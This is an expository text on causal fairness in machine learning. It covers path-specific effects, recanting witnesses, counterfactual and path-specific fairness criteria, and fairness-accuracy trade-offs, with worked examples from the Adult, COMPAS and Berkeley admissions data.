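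In the small Adult graph, the analyst can compute the effect along sex → income, the effect along sex → occupation → income, and the combined effect of the two paths through education. Without further assumptions, the analyst can't separate the two education paths, or find the effect of all the paths through occupation, because education also affects income by a route that bypasses occupation. The effect through occupation would show how much of the pay gap comes from the jobs women do, which is one of the first things most people would want to know.

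In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) imagine a college whose admissions committee considers race and test scores. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect test scores both directly, for example through access to test preparation, and through how well prepared applicants are for college. The committee might accept the effect that runs through preparation for college but object to the direct one. Nilforoshan and colleagues compute the objectionable effect by changing race along race → opportunities → test score → decision and leaving preparation for college as it was. They can do this because they have the model's equations. A committee with only data could not, because educational opportunity is a recanting witness by the criterion of Avin and colleagues.

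Under stronger assumptions, the analyst can compute all four effects. Le and colleagues show that this is possible if the equation for the outcome is linear and the two mediators don't interact in it, because then only the mediators' averages matter. If the mediators do interact, it is enough that the other equations are also linear and that a change of sex would add the same amount of education for everyone with the same age and other background characteristics, which is a strong assumption.

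The recanting twin approach avoids these assumptions by defining the path effects differently. Wherever a person would need a second, conflicting value of education, the analyst substitutes a random draw from people with the same background characteristics, as if borrowing it from a twin. The path effects can then be computed, and the effect along a path is zero whenever the path carries no effect for anyone. But in the model where everyone switches, the effect along sex → education → income is negative and its recanting-twin version is positive. Le and colleagues simulated 320 settings in which a path helped some people and hurt others. Across four scenarios, the twin effects had the wrong sign in 5% to 43% of cases and ranked the paths wrongly in 15% to 56%. The sign is right if a path affects everyone in the same direction, but an analyst would have to assume this because the data can't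 be used to verify it.

### Hidden causes of the mediator and the outcome

Even without a recanting witness, a hidden common cause of the mediator and the outcome can make the formulas give wrong answers. Suppose half of all families are wealthy, and 50% of people from wealthy families have high incomes, compared with 20% of everyone else. Neither sex nor a degree affects income. Everyone from a wealthy family has a degree, as do half of other men but no other women.

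Among people with degrees, 50% of women but 40% of men have high incomes, because a degree is stronger evidence of family wealth for women than for men. Among people without degrees, the rate is 20% for both. An analyst who doesn't know about family wealth would compute a direct effect of 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.5) = −0.05, an apparent penalty for being a man, and an indirect effect of 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.075. Both true effects are zero. The analyst would still get the correct total effect of zero, because wealth doesn't affect anyone's sex.

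Randomly assigning the attribute wouldn't fix this, because the confounding is between the degree and income. Randomly assigning degrees as well would remove it, but estimating the natural effects would still require an assumption about how a person's degree status as one sex relates to their income as the other. Pearl points out that measuring a natural direct effect by experiment would require testing the same people under both conditions.

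Some recent methods use measured proxies for the hidden cause, such as childhood neighbourhood as a stand-in for family wealth. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) develops four such strategies, and *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) considers the case where the witness itself is unmeasured. Both papers estimate the effect along the path that avoids the witness, such as sex → occupation → income, but don't separate the paths that run through it.

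### Bounds instead of a number

When the data are consistent with many values of an effect, an analyst can still look for the smallest and the largest. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) does this by sorting people into response types. If sex is the only measured cause of having a degree, there are four types: people who would have a degree as either sex, only as a man, only as a woman, or as neither. Nobody knows the share of each type, but together the shares must reproduce the rates in the data. The path-specific effect is a linear function of these shares, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find its exact minimum and maximum.

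In the kite example, the share of people who would never have a degree can be anything from zero to one-third. The effect along sex → education → occupation → income is therefore between 1/6 and 1/3, and the effect along sex → education → income is between −1/6 and 0. The two models of Avin and colleagues give the endpoints of these ranges. Both recanting-twin values fall outside the ranges, so neither is a possible value of the effect it replaces. The ranges are more useful here because they show that the path through occupation favours men whichever model is true.

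Wu and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, where they knew the true effects, and counted an effect as discriminatory if it exceeded 0.1. With a recanting witness but no hidden confounder, the true effect along the chosen paths was 0.179. An earlier method gave bounds of −0.261 and 0.266, which were too wide to show whether the effect exceeded 0.1. Their method gave bounds of 0.177 and 0.184. When they added a hidden common cause, the bounds for each of four groups widened to exactly one unit. For one group they were −0.455 and 0.545, around a true effect of 0.151. Tight bounds are therefore possible with a recanting witness, but in this test hidden confounding left even the sign of the effect unknown.

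Wu and colleagues also applied the method to seven variables from the Adult dataset, each reduced to two values, and bounded the effect of sex through all paths for eight groups defined by age, education and marital status. The effect was above 0.1 in four groups and within 0.1 of zero in one, and the bounds were too wide to place the other three in either category. An earlier method, designed for effects through all paths, had left four groups unsettled. These results depend on the graph they built. Reducing variables to two values discards information but keeps the problem small, since the number of possible response types grows quickly with the number of causes. A yes-or-no variable has four response types with one yes-or-no cause and 65,536 with four.

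Bounds are also needed to say how many people an effect harms. In the first version of the degree example, the direct effect was 0.10, because the high-income rate would rise from 0.22 to 0.32 if women kept their degree status but employers paid them as men. The same average effect could mean that 10% of people would gain a high income and nobody would lose one, or that all of the 22% who already had one would lose it and another 32% would gain one.

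Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Path-specific harm decomposition*, bound the share of people made worse off along each path. They assume that the average direct and indirect effects can be computed, so the uncertainty comes only from not seeing the same person in two situations. In their simulation, the average direct effect was positive (1.154), yet the direct effect made 41% of people worse off. The best possible bounds on that share were 22% and 45%. The shares for different paths don't add up to the total share, because harm along one path can cancel a benefit along another in the same person.

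Yan and colleagues also analysed Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that randomly offered housing vouchers to low-income families. The mediator was the poverty level of the families' neighbourhoods, and the outcome was adults' psychological distress. After allowing for sampling error, they concluded that the offer made at least 27% of participants worse off by routes other than neighbourhood poverty. For harm through neighbourhood poverty, the range was 0% to 97%, which is almost uninformative. The experiment assigned vouchers at random but not neighbourhoods, so even the 27% depends on the assumption that no hidden factor affected both where people lived and how distressed they were.

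### The standard fairness model

An analyst can avoid a recanting witness by treating the mediators as one group. The standard fairness model, which Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim introduced in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, sorts variables into four groups: the attribute, confounders, mediators and the outcome. The attribute and confounders affect the mediators and the outcome, and the mediators affect the outcome. The attribute and confounders may be associated for any reason. In the Adult dataset, sex could be the attribute, age a confounder and income the outcome, with education, occupation and hours as the mediators.

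The analyst needs to tell confounders from mediators, since mistaking a confounder for a mediator would change the results, but doesn't need to know which arrows connect the variables within each group. For example, it doesn't matter whether education affects occupation or the reverse. The analysis therefore requires much less causal knowledge than a causal discovery algorithm is designed to learn.

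The model splits the observed gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. Plečko and Bareinboim first separate the total effect from the spurious part. For each sex, they take the high-income rate there would be if everyone were of that sex and subtract the actual rate among people of that sex. The observed gap is the total effect plus this difference for women, minus this difference for men.

The second version of the degree example can be extended to include age, in a population with equal numbers of men and women. In this extension, 60% of men and 40% of women are older, and being older adds 0.1 to every high-income rate without affecting degrees. If everyone were a woman, the rate would be 0.27, compared with 0.26 for actual women, who are younger on average. If everyone were a man, it would be 0.49, compared with 0.50 for actual men. Subtracting the actual rates from the hypothetical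 ones gives 0.01 for women and −0.01 for men, and the spurious part is the difference between these, 0.02. The observed gap of 0.24 therefore consists of 0.14 from the direct effect, 0.08 from the indirect effect (with its sign reversed, as in the identity) and 0.02 from age.

These are averages over the whole population. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) uses a version by Zhang and Bareinboim that defines the direct and indirect effects for one group in the data, such as the women. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives its formula, in which the gap equals the spurious effect plus the indirect effect, minus the direct effect of the reverse change. The two versions can differ if, for instance, the direct effect of sex grows with age and the women in the data are younger than the men. A measure for a narrower group is more informative about its members, but *Fair Enough?*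 (2023) warns that it is also more likely to be impossible to compute from observational data alone.

Hidden causes are still a problem in the standard fairness model. If unmeasured family wealth affects both education and income, the split between direct and indirect effects will be wrong, as in the earlier example. Grouping the mediators also limits which fairness criteria an analyst can apply. An analyst who objects to every effect that runs through education, but accepts sex → occupation → income, can divide the mediators again and estimate the objectionable effect. This doesn't work if the analyst objects only to sex → education → income, because education is then a recanting witness.

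## What counterfactual and path-specific fairness require

An effect along a path is unfair only if it violates some fairness criterion. Researchers have proposed several, which can lead to different conclusions about the same decision and require different amounts of causal knowledge.

### Scoring a job applicant

Suppose a company ranks job applicants by a score based on their years of experience and a rating from their last manager. Women have less experience on average because they take more career breaks, and managers rate men more highly for the same work. With sex coded 1 for men and 0 for women, these invented equations describe the case:

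- Experience = 8 + 2 × sex + noise
- Rating = 60 + 5 × sex + noise
- Score = 2 × experience + rating

One woman has 9 years of experience and a rating of 62, so her noise terms are +1 and +2 and her score is 80. If she were a man with the same noise terms, she would have 11 years of experience, a rating of 67 and a score of 89.

Counterfactual fairness requires the two scores to be the same. Matt Kusner and colleagues defined it in *Counterfactual Fairness*. Let A be the sensitive attribute, X the person's other recorded characteristics, and Ŷ(a) the score the person would get if the attribute had the value a. The score is counterfactually fair if, for every score y and every alternative value a′:

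P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides of the equation refer to people whose actual record is x and a, so a person's noise carries over into the alternative world. The definition uses probabilities because the noise can't always be inferred exactly from a record.

The company might accept a difference that comes from experience but not one that comes from biased ratings. Path-specific counterfactual fairness, as Chiappa and Gillam define it, requires the decision to stay the same when the attribute is changed along the unfair paths only. Here the unfair paths are sex → rating → score and any direct arrow from sex to the score. The woman keeps her 9 years of experience but gets the rating of 67, which makes her score 85. Her actual score is 80, so the rule fails this test too.

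The supplement to *Counterfactual Fairness* contains a slightly different path-dependent version. It keeps every variable that is not on any unfair path at its recorded value and lets the others respond to the change. Both versions give the same result for this applicant. Their results can differ when a variable is on both a fair path and an unfair one, because the supplement's version lets that variable respond to the whole change, while Chiappa and Gillam's version lets it respond only to the part that arrives through unfair arrows.

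The company could add points to women's scores to make up for the differences:

| Rule | Her score | As a man along every path | As a man along the unfair paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × experience + rating | 80 | 89 | 85 |
| The same, plus 5 for women | 85 | 89 | 85 |
| The same, plus 9 for women | 89 | 89 | 85 |

The five-point rule satisfies only path-specific fairness, and the nine-point rule satisfies only counterfactual fairness, so satisfying one criterion does not guarantee satisfying the other. The nine-point bonus cancels what women lose through both experience and ratings. When only the unfair paths are counted, it gives women a net advantage of four points.

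Niki Kilbertus and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, label variables instead of paths. A variable is resolving if the analyst accepts its dependence on the attribute, as with experience in this case. Unresolved discrimination exists if a directed path from the attribute reaches the decision without passing through a resolving variable, as sex → rating → score does. A proxy stands in for the attribute, and the analyst doesn't want it to influence the decision. A rule avoids proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to any value would leave the distribution of decisions unchanged. If the company treats the rating as a proxy for sex, it has to ignore ratings altogether, and this woman loses credit for the two points that had nothing to do with her sex.

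### Averages, omitted inputs and identical applications

Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, proposed limiting the average effect along the unfair paths to a small range. Nilforoshan and colleagues give a definition that covers both this kind of requirement and the individual kind. Let D be a yes-or-no decision, Π the set of unfair paths, D(Π, a′) the decision if the attribute changed to a′ along those paths only, and W some of the recorded characteristics. Path-specific fairness then requires, for every a′:

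E[D(Π, a′) | W] = E[D | W]

The equation must hold for every kind of applicant if W contains the whole record, but only on average across all applicants if W is empty.

The average effect can be zero even when individual effects are large. Suppose the company uses the five-point rule but assigns applicants at random to two recruiters, one of whom adds ten points for men and the other ten points for women. The average effect along the unfair paths is zero, although every applicant's score would change by ten points if the recruiter saw a different sex. Kusner and colleagues object to average constraints because such constraints allow strong discrimination against half of the population and in favour of the other half. An analyst can find both effects by including the recruiter in W if the company records who scored each application, but no choice of W is sure to reveal a bias that depends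 on something nobody recorded.

Leaving sex out of the inputs doesn't guarantee that a rule is fair. The company's original rule never uses sex, but it fails both individual criteria because the ratings bring the managers' bias into the score.

Omitting the attribute can even create unfairness. In an example from *Counterfactual Fairness*, an insurer predicts accidents from a preference for red cars. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do drivers of one race, but race has no effect on aggressiveness or accidents. In a simple version, the preference is X = A + U and the accident rate is Y = U, where A is race and U is aggressiveness, and the two are independent with equal variance. A regression of accidents on X alone predicts X/2, so a driver's predicted rate would rise by half a unit if A changed from 0 to 1. A regression on X and A predicts X − A, which equals U and wouldn't change.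 The insurer needs to know a driver's race to subtract its influence on the choice of car. This works only because race doesn't affect accidents; otherwise, the same regression would include that effect in the prediction.

These corrections can look like discrimination to an auditor. A man with 9 years of experience and a rating of 62 scores 80 under all three company rules. A woman with an identical application scores 80 under the original rule, so a correspondence experiment that changed only the name would find no discrimination. Under the other two rules she scores 85 or 89, and the experiment would find discrimination against men. Kusner and colleagues point out that this compares different people with the same record. A woman who got a 62 from biased managers has higher noise than a man who got a 62, which in this example means she did better work. Counterfactual fairness compares each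 person with themselves, so a company that satisfies it may have to treat identical applications differently.

### What an analyst has to know

The criteria differ in how much they require beyond the data:

| Criterion | Causal knowledge | Individual noise | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Which variables the attribute affects, and equations for any of those the model uses | Only if the model uses affected variables | None |
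| Path-specific fairness for individuals | The graph, and equations for variables on unfair paths | Yes | Every path |
| Limit on the average unfair effect | The graph and conditional distributions | No | Every path |
| No unresolved discrimination | The graph | No | Each mediator, as resolving or not |
| No proxy discrimination | The graph and the effect of changing the proxy | No | Each proxy |

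Conditional distributions are enough for the average effect only if there is no recanting witness and no hidden confounding.

All of these approaches require data on the sensitive attribute to estimate its effects, and most also require it when the company makes a decision. For example, the company can't add five points to women's scores without knowing which applicants are women. A company that doesn't collect data on sex or race can use only models whose inputs the attribute doesn't affect, and someone still has to know which variables those are.

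Yao, Li and colleagues object in *Path-specific Causal Fair Prediction via Auxiliary Graph Structure Learning* that most path-specific methods need a causal graph in advance. Most also assume that nothing in the graph affects the sensitive attribute. That assumption is reasonable for sex, but a recommendation system may treat an item's popularity as sensitive, and popularity depends on the item's other characteristics.

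Their method learns the graph and the predictor together. The user marks the unfair arrows, and training adds a penalty proportional to the strength of those arrows. The model then reconstructs each person's data through the weakened graph, starting with variables that have no causes, and predicts from the reconstruction. Because the penalty pushes the marked arrows towards zero, the absence of one from the final graph isn't evidence that the attribute has no such effect in the world. The marks apply to single arrows, so a user can't accept an arrow on one path and reject it on another.

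### Using only what the attribute does not affect

The simplest way to satisfy counterfactual fairness is to predict only from variables that the attribute doesn't affect, since changing the attribute doesn't change them. In the small Adult graph, age is the only such variable when sex is the attribute, and age alone predicts income poorly. The rule also allows a model to use the race of a person's mother, which affects the person's own race but isn't affected by it. Kusner and colleagues respond that an analyst who protects race should protect the mother's race too.

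To use more information, the analyst can infer each person's noise and predict from it. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels of assumptions. The first uses only recorded variables that the attribute doesn't affect. The second adds hidden variables, whose probable values the analyst infers from each record. The third assumes exact equations with additive noise, as in the hiring case, so the analyst can calculate the noise by subtraction.

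"Counterfactual Fairness" tests three levels of assumptions on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance test. The first level allows only variables that race and sex don't affect. The researchers believed that race and sex affected all of these, so they had nothing to use. At the second level, they assumed that a hidden variable called knowledge affected the grades and test scores. At the third, they used race and sex to predict each student's test score and earlier grades, and kept the part that race and sex didn't explain.

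| Model | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| All variables, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| Inferred knowledge only | 0.929 |
| Unexplained parts only | 0.918 |

The two fair models had errors about 6% and 5% larger than the unrestricted one. When Kusner and colleagues changed the students' race in their fitted model, the predictions of the first two models shifted. Changing their sex made little difference, because the fitted effects of sex on grades and test scores were small. These tests assumed that the model with the hidden variable was true, so they can't show whether the fair models would be fair to actual students.

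The third level allows one check of the equations. If they are right and the analyst can calculate the noise exactly, the predictions must have the same distribution in every group. A difference would show that the equations are wrong, although equal distributions wouldn't prove them right.

Hidden variables need more caution because the analyst decides what they mean. In a second illustration, Kusner and colleagues modelled 38,609 police stops of men in New York in 2014 using a hidden factor called "criminality", which they assumed was independent of race. They did not claim a solid theoretical basis for the model. If a police force used such a factor to make decisions, the fairness of those decisions would depend on that assumption.

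### Limiting the average effect

Nabi and Shpitser fit the model while keeping the average unfair effect within set limits. In their analysis of the Adult data, they treated the direct effect of sex on income as unfair, along with every path that begins with sex → marital status. Because all the paths through that arrow were unfair, marital status never needed two conflicting values, so they could compute the effect. They expressed it as an odds ratio, where 1 means no effect. Chiappa and Gillam report that keeping the ratio between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 82% to 72%.

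Most of this loss came from discarding information about each person, not from removing the unfair effect. Marital status, education and work all carry some unfair influence in this graph, so the method averages over them when predicting instead of using the person's own values. In a single-author 2019 version of the paper, Chiappa repeated the analysis with an upper limit of 3.7 on the unfair effect. The unconstrained effect was already below that limit, at 3.64, but accuracy was still just 73.8%. Tightening the limit to 1.05 lowered accuracy only to 73.4%.

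Neither figure is good. About 24% of the people in the Adult dataset have high incomes, so a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right about 76% of the time. It would also satisfy every criterion described so far.

### Correcting a person's record

Chiappa and Gillam try to keep the individual information that averaging discards. For the woman in the hiring case, their method works as follows:

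1. Infer the noise in her rating, which is +2.
2. Set her sex to the baseline value, a man, along the unfair arrow, and recompute her rating as 67.
3. Recompute anything that depends on the rating, using her actual sex along fair arrows.
4. Calculate her score from the corrected values, with her sex also set to the baseline along the direct arrow.

Her score is then 2 × 9 + 67 = 85. Averaging over ratings would instead give her the average man's rating of 65 and a score of 83, so she would lose the two points by which she did better than average.

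The correction depends on having the right equations. If sex affects ratings differently at different ages and the equation leaves this out, the omitted effect ends up in the inferred noise. The noise then carries information about sex, and so does the corrected score. To address this, Chiappa and Gillam use neural networks to infer hidden factors and penalise differences between men's and women's distributions of those factors.

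On the Adult data, Chiappa got an accuracy of 82.7% without any correction and 81.2% with the correction but no penalty. With the strongest penalty, accuracy fell to 73.4%. Chiappa judged that a fair model had an accuracy of about 78%, because at that point the distributions for men and women looked similar. An accuracy of 78% is only about two points better than predicting a low income for everyone. On a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, accuracy stayed at 76% whatever the penalty, so the loss of accuracy from this method varies a great deal between datasets.

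A drop in accuracy can also be a sign that a fairness correction worked. Chiappa and Gillam altered the Berkeley admissions data to add direct discrimination against women. A model that used both sex and department predicted the altered decisions with 71.6% accuracy, and one that used only the effect of department reached 67.9%. Their corrected model reached 67.1%. Most of its drop from 71.6% came from no longer reproducing the discrimination they had added.

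### Tuning derivatives

Comparing two values of an attribute works well for sex but less well for age, since there are many pairs of ages to compare. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the derivative, which is the rate at which a prediction changes with age. The derivative along a path is the product of the derivatives along its arrows. The paper requires the path's derivative to be zero along unfair paths, for everyone and at every age.

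They also require the model's derivatives along fair paths to match those in the data, so that the model keeps the full effect of factors such as experience. This rules out predicting the same outcome for everyone, which the other criteria allow.

The two requirements can conflict. Suppose that the direct effect of age on pay is unfair, that the effect of experience is fair, and that experience raises pay more for older workers than for younger ones. To match the data, the model must respond to experience differently at different ages, but then it is using age. Edström and colleagues proved that a predictor can meet both requirements only if there is no such interaction. With x for the attribute, w for the fair variable and pa for all the direct causes of the outcome, the condition is:

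∂²E[Y | pa] / ∂w∂x = 0

They call this a strong assumption in practice, and their method allows a compromise when it fails:

1. Train a neural network in the usual way, using the direct causes of the outcome.
2. Make a copy to serve as the starting point for the fair model.
3. Retrain the copy with penalties for departing from the first network's predictions, for having any derivative along unfair arrows, and for departing from the first network's derivatives along fair arrows.

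The user chooses the weights of the last two penalties. The method needs a graph with labelled paths but not the equations that generate the data.

Edström and colleagues tested it on 500 simulated datasets at each of six noise levels, for two kinds of outcome. When the outcome was a sum of its causes, stronger penalties improved the model on both requirements. When the outcome was a product, so that its causes interacted, stronger penalties reduced the unfair derivative but didn't bring the fair derivatives closer to their true values.

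They also tried penalising only the unfair derivative, which is similar to leaving the attribute out. In the additive case, this predicted the outcome better than their full method because the model shifted some of the attribute's influence to two correlated variables. The same may happen when an employer drops age from a model, with part of age's effect shifting to experience.

### When fairness leads to a lottery

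A committee with limited places that must satisfy counterfactual or path-specific fairness can choose only among rules that meet that criterion. Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, there is a rule that violates the criterion and that everyone in a large class of decision-makers would prefer to the best rule that satisfies it.

In their college admissions example, the committee sees only race and test scores. The college wants graduates and diversity, and its decision-makers differ only in how much weight they give to diversity. The theorem has these conditions:

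- The decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within each racial group.
- Every group can include applicants worth admitting.
- Applicants' value to the college varies continuously, so that no large number of them are exactly tied.
- The characteristics in W take a finite number of values, and at least two of these occur in every group.

For almost every distribution of applicants that meets the conditions, there is some feasible alternative that all the decision-makers prefer to the fair rule. "Almost every" here means that the exceptions make up a negligible share of the possible distributions. The last condition excludes a limit on a single average over the whole population, but the theorem does apply if the limit must hold separately within, for example, each of two regions.

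Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants, in which one group had fewer educational opportunities on average. They found the best rule that satisfied each causal criterion they tried. In every case, some other rule produced both more graduates and a more diverse class. Under counterfactual fairness, the best rule was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance. The best rule was also this lottery when they treated only the path race → opportunities → test score → decision as unfair.

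A second theorem explains the lottery. Counterfactual fairness requires each applicant's chance of admission to equal the average chance of the people that applicant might have been in the other group. For the applicants with the highest chance, the average can be that high only if all of those people have the same chance. If these applicants might have had any test score, then everyone in the other group must have the highest chance. Every remaining applicant's chance must equal an average over that group, so all applicants have the same chance.

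This theorem assumes a finite number of possible records and requires fairness for every kind of record. It also assumes that a person with a given record could have had any other record if they had belonged to the other group, except that characteristics the attribute doesn't affect would stay the same. A rule may use those characteristics, so if the committee also knew applicants' ages, and race had no connection with age, it could select by age but not by test score.

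Defenders of these criteria can question whether every other record was possible for a given person. In the hiring case, every woman's rating would be exactly five points higher if she were a man, so a woman with a 62 could only have had a 67. The company can then satisfy path-specific fairness without a lottery by adding five points to each woman's rating. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge this exception but expect it to be rare, since race probably affects test scores in complicated ways that differ between people.

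Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether an attribute affects everyone equally. Kusner and colleagues' third level assumes equations in which it does. Their second level is still subject to the theorem, because a committee can't see an applicant's hidden variables and has to estimate them from the record, and the theorem covers any rule based on the record alone. The assumption of equal effects can be partly tested, because if race shifted all scores by the same amount and there were no confounding, the distribution of scores would have the same shape in every group. But the shapes could also match if the effect differed between individuals.

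Another possible reply is that the decision-makers in the theorem care about graduates and diversity, but none of them objects to race influencing a decision as such, so the theorem doesn't answer someone who does. Kusner and colleagues add that a fair decision can have benefits outside the decision itself. If a bank lends to women on fair terms and customers still avoid businesses owned by women, the bank may lose money at first, but more of those businesses may survive, and customers' attitudes may change as a result.

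Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the constraint and choose the rule with the best expected consequences, counting diversity as one of them. The college would also need causal knowledge for this, to estimate what would happen to the applicants it admits, and it would have to decide how much to value diversity.

### The cost of blocking each path

Plečko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, accept that fairness and accuracy usually conflict and measure how much each path contributes to the conflict. They use the standard fairness model, which has direct, indirect and spurious effects. The excess loss from blocking an effect is the increase in prediction error when the analyst adds it to those already blocked:

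Excess loss = error with the effect blocked − error before blocking it

The accuracy lost by blocking an effect depends on which effects the analyst has already blocked. Three effects can be blocked in six orders, so Plečko and Bareinboim average the loss over all six. They average the reduction in the gap between groups in the same way, then divide it by the average loss. The ratio measures how much blocking each effect narrows the gap per unit of accuracy lost.

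To find the errors, they train a neural network for each combination of blocked effects. Training penalises any blocked effect that isn't zero and any allowed effect that differs from its size in the actual outcomes. They then search for the weakest penalty at which statistical tests on separate data detect no violation. With little test data, a model could pass despite a sizeable unfair effect. The tests also measure averages, so a model could pass if its unfair effects on different individuals cancel out.

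In one application, Plečko and Bareinboim used the COMPAS dataset, which records whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, reoffended within two years. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who reoffended above a random person who didn't. The indirect effect of race ran through criminal record and the seriousness of the charge. Blocking it lowered AUROC by about 12% and the racial gap in predictions by 5%. Blocking the spurious effect, which came from age and gender, lowered AUROC by 6% and the gap by 3%. Blocking the direct effect lowered AUROC by almost nothing.

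By these rounded figures, the spurious effect gives a slightly better return, 0.5 compared with about 0.4. In their illustration, the analysts propose blocking the direct and spurious effects and leaving the indirect one.

The next example uses 2018 census data on the salaries of US government employees, with gender as the attribute. Blocking the indirect effect again reduced accuracy the most, but this time blocking the direct effect narrowed the gap the most relative to the accuracy lost. The analysts in that illustration choose to block only the direct effect.

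Other researchers have found little or no conflict between fairness and accuracy. Plečko and Bareinboim explain that many of them tested criteria such as equal error rates, which a perfectly accurate model always satisfies. But if sex affects an outcome, it also affects a perfect prediction of that outcome, so the prediction fails any criterion that forbids that effect.

All of these losses in accuracy are measured against the recorded outcome, which may be biased. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that sends more police to some neighbourhoods and therefore makes more arrests there, even if residents commit no more crime than people elsewhere. A model that ignored the extra policing might predict crime better, even though it would predict arrests less accurately.

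## Which paths count as unfair

Every path-specific criterion requires someone to decide which paths are unfair, and a causal graph doesn't contain that decision. The graph for the Berkeley admissions case has only three variables, but people who agree on every arrow in it can still disagree about whether the outcome was fair to women.

### The Berkeley admissions case

In 1973, Berkeley admitted about 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. Peter Bickel and two colleagues showed in the standard analysis, published in *Science* in 1975, that the rates differed mainly because women applied to more selective departments. In the causal graph, sex affects admission directly if committees treated men and women differently, and indirectly through the applicant's choice of department.

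The six largest departments received 4,526 of the 12,763 applications:

| Department | Applicants | Women among applicants | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 933 | 12% | 62% | 82% |
| B | 585 | 4% | 63% | 68% |
| C | 918 | 65% | 37% | 34% |
| D | 792 | 47% | 33% | 35% |
| E | 584 | 67% | 28% | 24% |
| F | 714 | 48% | 6% | 7% |

Together, these departments admitted about 45% of the men and 30% of the women, although four of the six admitted women at a higher rate than men. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, a teaching note based on a statistics textbook, removes the influence of department choice by weighting each department by its total number of applicants. The weighted admission rates are 39% for men and 43% for women.

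The natural direct effect weights the departments by one sex's applications instead. If the committees had treated the women as men, the women's admission rate would have stayed almost the same. If they had treated the men as women, the men's rate would have risen by about 7 points, mostly because of department A. So the direct effect is about zero or in women's favour, depending on the reference group. The result of about zero is an average, in which department A's gap in favour of women cancels smaller gaps in favour of men in departments C and E, where far more women applied than to A.

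On these figures, the path through department choice accounts for all of women's disadvantage. Chiappa and Gillam call this path "not unfair", and *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) describes the same labelling, in which only the direct path is unfair. The argument for this labelling is that a committee can choose only among the people who apply to its department. Men and women who applied to department F had nearly the same chance of admission, 6% or 7%. Equalising the overall rates would have required some committees to prefer women to equally good men, or Berkeley to move places between fields.

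Bickel and colleagues cleared the committees of bias, but they still thought bias had affected the outcome. They wrote, in a passage that Loftus and colleagues quote, that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" toward fields that were more crowded, less well funded and led to poorer jobs. Loftus and colleagues conclude that the outcome can still be judged unfair because of what influenced women's choices. Berkeley itself may have been responsible for some of those influences. If a department had a reputation for treating women badly, women would have avoided it, and the graph would show this as an effect of sex on department choice.

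Both sides can be right, because they are judging different parties. The department path is evidence that women had a worse chance of graduate education, but not that admissions committees discriminated. Schools, families and perhaps the university shared responsibility for that worse chance. *Fair Enough?* points out that the causal structure can't determine whether this path is fair. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022), which proposes a framework for legal audits, also treats whether such a path is justifiable as the core issue.

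Even the conclusion about the admissions committees depends on an assumption about hidden causes. The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel that an unrecorded factor, such as an applicant's state of residence, might have affected both department choice and admission. The data also contain no measure of qualifications. If the few women who applied to department B were much better qualified than the men, the department could have discriminated against women even though it admitted 68% of them and 63% of the men.

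Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, tested whether a model without a direct arrow from sex to admission could fit the six departments' figures if hidden causes were allowed. They drew a million sets of probabilities consistent with the data, and every one was compatible with such a model. Models with the arrow also fit, so the researchers call the fairness of the admissions "undecidable". For department A, a formula in their paper narrows the direct effect of being a woman on the chance of admission only to between −84 and +80 percentage points.

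### Rules for labelling paths

Analysts could argue for each label separately, but a few general rules can settle most of them. One is that the direct path is always unfair. This rule seems suited to decisions, where a direct effect of sex means that otherwise identical men and women are treated differently, but its verdict depends on which variables the graph includes. The direct arrow in the small Adult graph also covers differences in hours, which the graph omits. Adding hours moves that part of the effect to a new path, which CDEI would accept as legitimate, so the verdict changes even though the incomes are the same.

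A second rule makes a path unfair if it runs through a proxy for the attribute, such as a name or address. Chiappa and Gillam's analysis of the Adult data, like Nabi and Shpitser's before it, treats marital status as such a proxy. An employer who pays married people more, and so pays men more, would be hard to defend. But the arrow from sex to marital status is doubtful in this dataset, because the gap in marriage rates between men and women may mostly reflect whom the survey included. Applying the rule can therefore classify a path as unfair when it isn't causal.

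Under another rule, a path is fair if it runs through something relevant to the job, such as education. This rule can miss unfairness in the arrow from sex to education, because job relevance concerns only the arrow from education to pay. For example, an engineering firm has good reason to hire engineers, even if universities kept women out of engineering.

A single variable can also mix relevant and irrelevant influences. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* discusses a Black high-school student with a grade average of 3.7, where both knowledge and race affect grades. If being white confers an advantage in grading, an analyst who accepts only the effect of knowledge should check whether an employer treated him fairly by comparing him with a white student whose average is higher than 3.7. Labelling grades as job-relevant and comparing two students with 3.7 would ignore the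 advantage in grading.

Weekly hours are even harder to classify. They are a fair explanation if the question is whether employers paid women less for the same work, because someone who works half as long will earn about half as much in a year. But if the question is why women earn less, hours are part of what needs explaining. Women may have chosen shorter hours, taken them because of childcare, or accepted them because employers offered nothing longer. The Adult file doesn't distinguish these cases, so the path through hours has to be labeled fair or unfair for all of them together.

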